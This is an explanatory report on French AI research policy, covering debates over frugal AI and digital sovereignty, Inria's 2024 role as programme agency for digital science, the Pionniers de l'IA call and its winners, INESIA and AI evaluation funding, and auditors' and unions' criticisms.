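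The deputy Alexandre Sabatou asked whether this enthusiasm for frugal AI was just an excuse for Europe's smaller investments. Gerbeau denied it, citing limits on energy and the scientific interest of cleverer methods. Patrick Pérez, who heads the Paris AI laboratory Kyutai, added that robots and vehicles need small models anyway. They are right about such uses, but tasks that small models cannot do still depend on large ones. Laurent Simon, a professor in Bordeaux, told the same hearing that a model has to learn language from a vast number of examples before it can be made smaller.

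### Objections

Latombe raised the most concrete objection in 2021, about the pandemic app that warned people who had been near an infected person. Inria had led the group of companies and research bodies that built the app, StopCovid, later called TousAntiCovid. France did not use the system that Apple and Google offered for this purpose, because it wanted the state to decide how the app worked. Most of its neighbours, including Germany, did use that system, and Latombe asked why France had failed to persuade any of them to follow its approach.

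Sportisse answered that the underlying protocols were Franco-German, developed by Inria and the Fraunhofer research organisation, and that sovereign governments had then made other choices under time pressure. He said it was not his place to comment on those choices. The episode supports his diagnosis better than his remedy. Apple restricted what an app could do with Bluetooth in the background, so the French app worked poorly on iPhones unless people kept it open. France had written its own software but still depended on Apple, which controlled the operating system.

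Henri Verdier, who directs the Inria Foundation and used to be France's ambassador for digital affairs, has made a broader objection. He told an inquiry on 10 March 2026 that he was not speaking for Inria. He shares the concern about dependence, but in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 2* (2026) he argues that complete independence does not exist, even for the United States, which backed down in a trade dispute when China threatened to raise the price of rare earths. He also said it is not enough "to change the nationality of the tyrant", as he sees no gain in replacing an American monopoly with a French one.

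Verdier's favourite example was India, where the state requires banks to offer a free common interface for payments. More than 600 payment services compete on it. Google's is among the biggest, but Google owns neither the data nor the infrastructure, so it cannot shut anyone out. Verdier values free software, open standards and shared resources such as Wikipedia for the same reason. They stop any single company from taking control of the whole system, though they do not give France that control either.

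Sportisse would accept much of this. He has never called for self-sufficiency, and in 2021 he proposed building alternatives in coalitions and keeping web standards in an open, multilateral framework. But unlike Verdier, who thinks open resources prevent capture, Sportisse thinks a company can capture the people and businesses around a toolkit even when the code is free. PyTorch's move to a foundation slightly supports Verdier's view, though Meta made that move voluntarily.

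When Sabatou asked whether France should develop its own AI systems for researchers in each discipline, Pérez, speaking as a scientist, objected that research is worldwide and that open-source tools would serve it better. Gerbeau said he had nothing against companies making such tools, but that people subscribe to OpenAI because their colleagues do and cannot easily leave without a European alternative.

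Verdier's inquiry ended in July 2026 with a report by the deputy Cyrielle Chatelain, *Les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques dans le secteur du numérique* (2026). In a summary for the public, *Une enquête sur nos vulnérabilités*, she argued that effective, free and sovereign alternatives already exist. Like Verdier, she wants France and Europe to build on digital commons. She also wants them to back these commons with strong regulation and a solid digital industry.

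## What has Inria's role as programme agency changed?

In 2024 the French state made Inria its programme agency for digital science. Besides doing its own research, the institute now proposes national programmes, picks many of the projects in them and passes money on to universities and other institutes. It had done something similar for AI since 2018, so the change is partly one of scale. But Inria now has much more influence over what outside researchers can get funding for, and some of its partners doubt that an institute with its own laboratories should have so much influence.

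### Why the state wanted programme agencies

Universities employ 53% of France's public research staff, and national institutes such as Inria and the CNRS employ 44%. They share many laboratories, but each institution sets its own strategy. According to *Les agences de programmes* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, the government had no single body to ask when it wanted a whole field to work on one problem. A 2013 law requires a national research strategy every five years, but the last one expired in 2020. France's failure to produce a Covid-19 vaccine became the usual example of the possible consequences.

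The state had tried to solve the problem in 2009 and 2010 with the research alliances, including Allistene, which Cosnard led. Researchers were enthusiastic at first, but the alliances had little money and no national programmes to run, and the enthusiasm soon faded. From 2017 the state funded chosen subjects instead. It spent €310 million on a first set of priority programmes and in 2021 set aside €3 billion for a larger set, known as PEPR, which now has 47 programmes. National institutes led most of them.

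AI was one of the first fields in which a single institute took charge. After Macron's 2018 announcement, the government sent Inria a formal mission letter in June 2019. The research part of the strategy received €555 million between 2018 and 2022. The Cour found that this job had already changed how Inria worked, because the institute had to plan for laboratories other than its own.

In June 2023 Philippe Gillet, a professor and former chief of staff to a research minister, recommended giving several institutes this kind of role permanently. Macron announced seven programme agencies that December. Inria would cover software and algorithms, while the CEA, the atomic and alternative energy commission, would cover electronic components and digital infrastructure. In July 2024 ministers asked the heads of the institutes mainly to propose national research programmes, study where their field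 was heading, and bring together the people working in it.

Macron had spoken of "transforming" the institutes into agencies. Taken literally, this would have meant moving most of their researchers to universities and leaving the institutes to plan and fund research, as many federal agencies do in the United States. Gillet had proposed only to give the institutes an extra task. The government chose his version, partly because it wanted the agencies to be ready in 18 months. Each agency is therefore a department of its host institute, with no separate legal existence.

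### From a proposal to a laboratory

Inria's chief executive presides over the digital agency and appoints its executive director. In practice, the agency's board is a committee of 19 partners, including the CNRS, the CEA, associations of universities and engineering schools, and two committees that represent industry. A separate committee is supposed to connect the agency with the ministries, but it met only once in 2024, and the important discussions took place elsewhere.

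The agency begins by writing an outline of a programme, which then has to pass six stages:

1. A committee under the research minister decides which outlines deserve a full proposal.
2. The Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), the national research funding agency, has three outside experts review the proposal. The ministry's security and defence official has to approve their names.
3. Officials from the ministries concerned question the agency and give an opinion.
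4. The executive committee of France 2030, the state's investment plan, decides whether to fund the programme.
5. The prime minister signs off on anything above €15 million. Below that, the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement, the office that runs France 2030 for the prime minister, can sign.
6. The ANR and the agency agree a contract.

In the first round, in July 2024, the agencies submitted 22 outlines worth €643 million. Inria's agency submitted five of its own and one with the CEA:

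| Programme | July 2024 | Full proposal, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of AI, including its safety | €20 million | €20 million |
| Digital twins (computer models of real places or objects) | €20 million | €20 million |
| AI for science | €20 million | €5 million |
| Hardware and software components for AI, with the CEA | €55 million | €40 million |
| Apollo (software for public policy) | €10 million | none |
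| Integrated digital vision | €10 million | none |

Apollo survived because the state let the agency take it over from Inria. Together, the agencies submitted 15 full proposals requesting €355 million, but the government had reserved €300 million. The government promised a decision by the end of 2024 and gave one in the summer of 2025, seven months late. Political instability explains some of the delay, but the Cour also blamed the number of stages in the process. Inria's agency and the CEA's components agency warned that in AI any delay could leave a proposal partly out of date.

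The money comes from France 2030 through the ANR. The host institute transfers shares of it to the other participating institutions, whose researchers work alongside Inria's. Most of the money pays people, including doctoral students and postdocs hired for a project, but 20% to 25% goes to management and governance. Nacer Meddah, president of the Cour's third chamber, told deputies that this share was about the European average.

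Inria can share the lead of a programme. It designed AIKO with CIRAD, an agricultural research institute, to give scientists AI tools trained on research publications. According to *French Program Agency for Digital Science and Technology* (Proust, 2025), the programme needs computing capacity and clearer rights to reuse publications, including standard clauses in subscription contracts. Inria can ask publishers for these clauses but cannot impose them.

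Inria also has no authority over its partners. Unlike the CNRS or Inserm, the health research institute, it has no general power under the research code to coordinate or direct research in its field, and it cannot tell a university what to study or whom to hire. Its influence comes from choosing projects. Since August 2025 the ANR has been able to sign one contract for a whole programme instead of one for each project, which gives the agencies more freedom to direct programmes. The Cour des comptes wants to let the agencies continue, change or stop projects without returning to the ministries, but the investment secretariat defends the existing committees.

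### Sportisse's plan for Inria

Sportisse told the auditors that he stood by the aim of "transforming Inria into a programme agency", much as Macron had put it, but he did not mean that Inria would give up research. The 2024–2028 performance contract, which Inria and the state signed in early 2025, makes building the agency the first objective but keeps both of the jobs that Inria calls *faire* (doing research) and *faire faire* (getting others to do it).

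The plan also predates Macron's speech. Inria had been preparing for this role since 2021, when it set up a committee with several ministries to oversee its programmes. This gave it a head start over institutes that had to build an agency from nothing. The CNRS, which Petit then led, was at first reluctant or even hostile because, it said, nobody had reviewed what the alliances had achieved, and the agencies' role and funding were uncertain.

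In 2025 Inria's agency expected to employ the equivalent of 56 full-time staff, while the CNRS's agency expected to employ fewer than three. Most of the 56 worked on programmes Inria already had, and only 3.3 posts were for running the agency. The agency was responsible for almost €47 million that year, of which €41.7 million was for research programmes. Salaries, rent and other running costs came to about €5.3 million. The research ministry contributed €945,000 towards these, and Inria and its partners had to cover most of the rest. Inria estimates that the agency makes up 15% to 20% of Inria's activity.

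Its programmes also cover many fields besides AI, including cybersecurity, quantum computing, digital health and education. Inria (2025) lists digital technology for defence among its fields as well. One programme supports risky research that might lead to a breakthrough.

Sportisse's distrust of calls for projects fits the way the agencies work, since they mostly choose projects directly. Only about a tenth of the money they requested in November 2024 was for calls. The government also wanted direct selection, because researchers complain about the time they spend on applications that usually fail. Direct selection saves that time, but it makes the agency's fairness more important, since a team it overlooks may have no way to apply.

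### Pionniers de l'IA

The government launched its best-known AI call for projects, *Pionniers de l'IA* ("AI pioneers"), in September 2025, in the third phase of the national AI strategy, and asked Bpifrance and Inria's agency to run it. Companies and public laboratories can apply, alone or together, with new AI technologies or uses that might have a large economic effect.

In Bpifrance's *Appel à projets des Pionniers de l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), applicants start with a first phase, and only those whose projects still look technically and economically ambitious go on to the next. They could enter in November 2025, March 2026 or June 2026, and the prime minister can close the call early if the money runs out. The phases let the state back many uncertain ideas without committing to fund all of them to the end.

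Bpifrance and Inria both assess the projects at each stage. Inria's *Call for Experts for the Evaluation of “AI Pioneers” Applications* (2025) invited scientists to join a panel to review proposals from public research. Inria's knowledge of the field helps because a bank would struggle to judge whether a new method of training robots is likely to work.

On 18 June 2026 the government named 28 winners from the second round, which brought the total to 51. Ten of the 28 projects are in health, according to the list from the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement (2026). They include software to read MRI scans for gynaecological disease and a model to predict whether a stroke patient will have another stroke. Companies lead 21 of the projects, among them DeepHawk, the factory-inspection startup that Inria Startup Studio had supported.

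Inria itself leads four:

- Beepfake aims to alter recordings, images and videos so that people cannot use them to train AI models without permission.
- Certisen combines generative AI with mathematical proof to design communication networks for cars, factories and aircraft.
- Crescendo is a simulator that should let robots learn from less data.
- AI-DEtech compares 3D scans of a building site with the plans, on an ordinary laptop.

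Certisen is close to the pairing of AI and proof tools that Gerbeau had suggested to parliament a few months earlier.

The universities of Montpellier and Brest and the Paris public hospitals are the only other public institutions leading winning projects in this round. Inria therefore leads four of the seven winning projects led by public institutions, in a competition it helps to judge. This does not show that Inria favoured its own teams, since it may have submitted more proposals than the others, it has many AI specialists, and Bpifrance also assesses the projects. But Inria should expect people to ask whether it did, and it could answer them by publishing how many proposals each institution submitted and who reviewed Inria's.

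It is too early to judge the technology. The 28 projects have support only for their first phases, and auditors will examine the work during 2027.

### INESIA and the evaluation of AI

Inria now works on AI safety and reliability through both the programme agency and the evaluation institute INESIA. The state launched INESIA on 31 January 2025 to protect national security and give the public more reason to trust AI. The economy ministry's enterprise directorate and the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security direct the institute, which, like the programme agencies, has no legal personality.

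INESIA's members are Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the state's centre of expertise on digital regulation (PEReN) and the national testing laboratory, LNE. LNE (2025) counts more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, including language, image and robotics systems, over more than 15 years. INESIA gave a common structure to people who largely knew each other already. PEReN had been Inria's partner in the Regalia project, and Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, an interview with its AI programme head Fabien Le Voyer and the researcher Karteek Alahari, traces INESIA back to bilateral agreements that Inria had held with the other three members for several years.

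On 22 September 2026 Inria announced a research programme on evaluating AI. According to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), the programme has €13.5 million to study the safety and reliability of increasingly complex systems, and Inria runs it as programme agency within France 2030. The announcement's title calls it a scientific roadmap for the evaluation and security of AI.

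INESIA and the new programme have closely related aims, but INESIA coordinates testing while the programme pays for research. Inria takes part in both, so it should be easy for INESIA to use the programme's methods. If Gerbeau was right about how much work remains, INESIA needs them.

Inria first proposed this programme in July 2024, when it asked for €20 million over four years. If the two figures cover the same costs, the budget fell by about a third, more than the 15% cut needed to fit all the agencies' requests into €300 million. The budget is also small compared with those of some other Inria programmes. The programme on reducing the environmental damage done by digital technology, which Inria and the investment secretariat launched in June 2026, has a budget of €25 million, according to the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement's *France 2030 : lancement d’un programme de recherche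 pour un numérique écoresponsable* (2026).

Timing may matter more than money, because more than two years passed between the first outline and the launch, and a test planned for the models of 2024 may be of little use for evaluating those of 2026. Unlike most of the agencies' programmes, the 2024 proposal included a call for projects. This would help the programme keep up, because teams could propose methods that nobody had thought of when Inria wrote the plan.

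### Partners, auditors and unions

The Cour des comptes examined the agencies between March and June 2025, before their trial period had ended. It read their documents, interviewed the people involved and sent a questionnaire to members of the partner committees. It broadly supported the idea of programme agencies and praised how quickly they had prepared programmes, but criticised the state for not deciding whether they should mainly coordinate or also make choices.

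Inria's agency had clearly decided to make choices, and it was more closely tied to its host institute than any other programme agency except the one at the French space agency, which has run national programmes since 1961. Its executive director reports to Inria's general management, and the agency accounts for its programmes to Inria's board. Other institutes keep the agency more separate from the institute. At the CNRS, the agency's director takes no part in the institute's decisions, and at Inrae, the agricultural research institute, the agency's director attends management meetings only for items that concern the agency.

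Several people told the auditors that Inria's model could be "asphyxiating" for digital research, much of which takes place at the CNRS, the CEA and the universities. In the questionnaire, four of the 14 partners who answered about Inria's agency felt that it did not involve them properly in its work. This was the highest share for any agency, though one or two different answers could have changed the ranking.

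Inria rejected the word "asphyxiating". It argued that strategic programmes let the state guarantee lasting support for research teams, whoever employs them. It also regretted that the auditors had not questioned the 15 universities it works with most closely, and thought this made its partners look less satisfied than they were. The auditors replied that they had used the same method for every agency. They accepted Inria's point about funding but said it did not show whether the institutions worked well together.

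Inria's reply is partly reasonable, since a CNRS team with four years of funding from an Inria programme is better off than one with none. But the team may still object that a competitor chose the subject, and asking Inria's closest partners would probably not have revealed that complaint.

The auditors also found practices at Inria that others could copy. Inria was the only host to advertise the post of executive director, and it recruited Sophie Proust from industry. The Cour thought Inria's joint centres with nine universities could be a model for the other agencies in building local links, and its performance contract a good example of how to write the new role into an institute's goals.

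When Meddah presented the findings to deputies on 19 November 2025, Charles de Courson asked whether the agencies might become the "hired guns" of the institutes that house them. Meddah answered that the agencies' value would be in doubt if they only protected their hosts' interests. The Cour proposed measuring what share of the money goes to other institutions, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 042* (2025). This would test Inria's fairness better than another questionnaire, because it does not depend on who answers.

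Meddah was also worried about industry, because the agencies can run programmes only between public bodies and companies mostly give advice. Pionniers de l'IA partly gets round this limit by pairing Inria's agency with Bpifrance, which can support companies.

SNESUP (2026), a statement by a union for university staff, objects to the reform itself. The union complained that the state had set up the agencies quietly, without changing any law or decree, and that the heads of the institutes were very willing to take part because doing so let them transform their own organisations. It did not single out Sportisse, but its description of the heads fits him better than most. The Cour agreed that the legal basis was thin, especially for Inria, but thought that starting without new rules had been sensible. It recommended writing the role into the institutes' statutes so that the agencies would last.

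That will not help much if the funding ends. France 2030 ends in 2027, and in 2025 the auditors could find no funds for the agencies' programmes beyond the €300 million. They warned that the agencies could then end up like the alliances. Inria has more to lose than the other hosts because it has built the largest agency, and 32 of the 56 people the agency planned to employ in 2025 were on fixed-term contracts.
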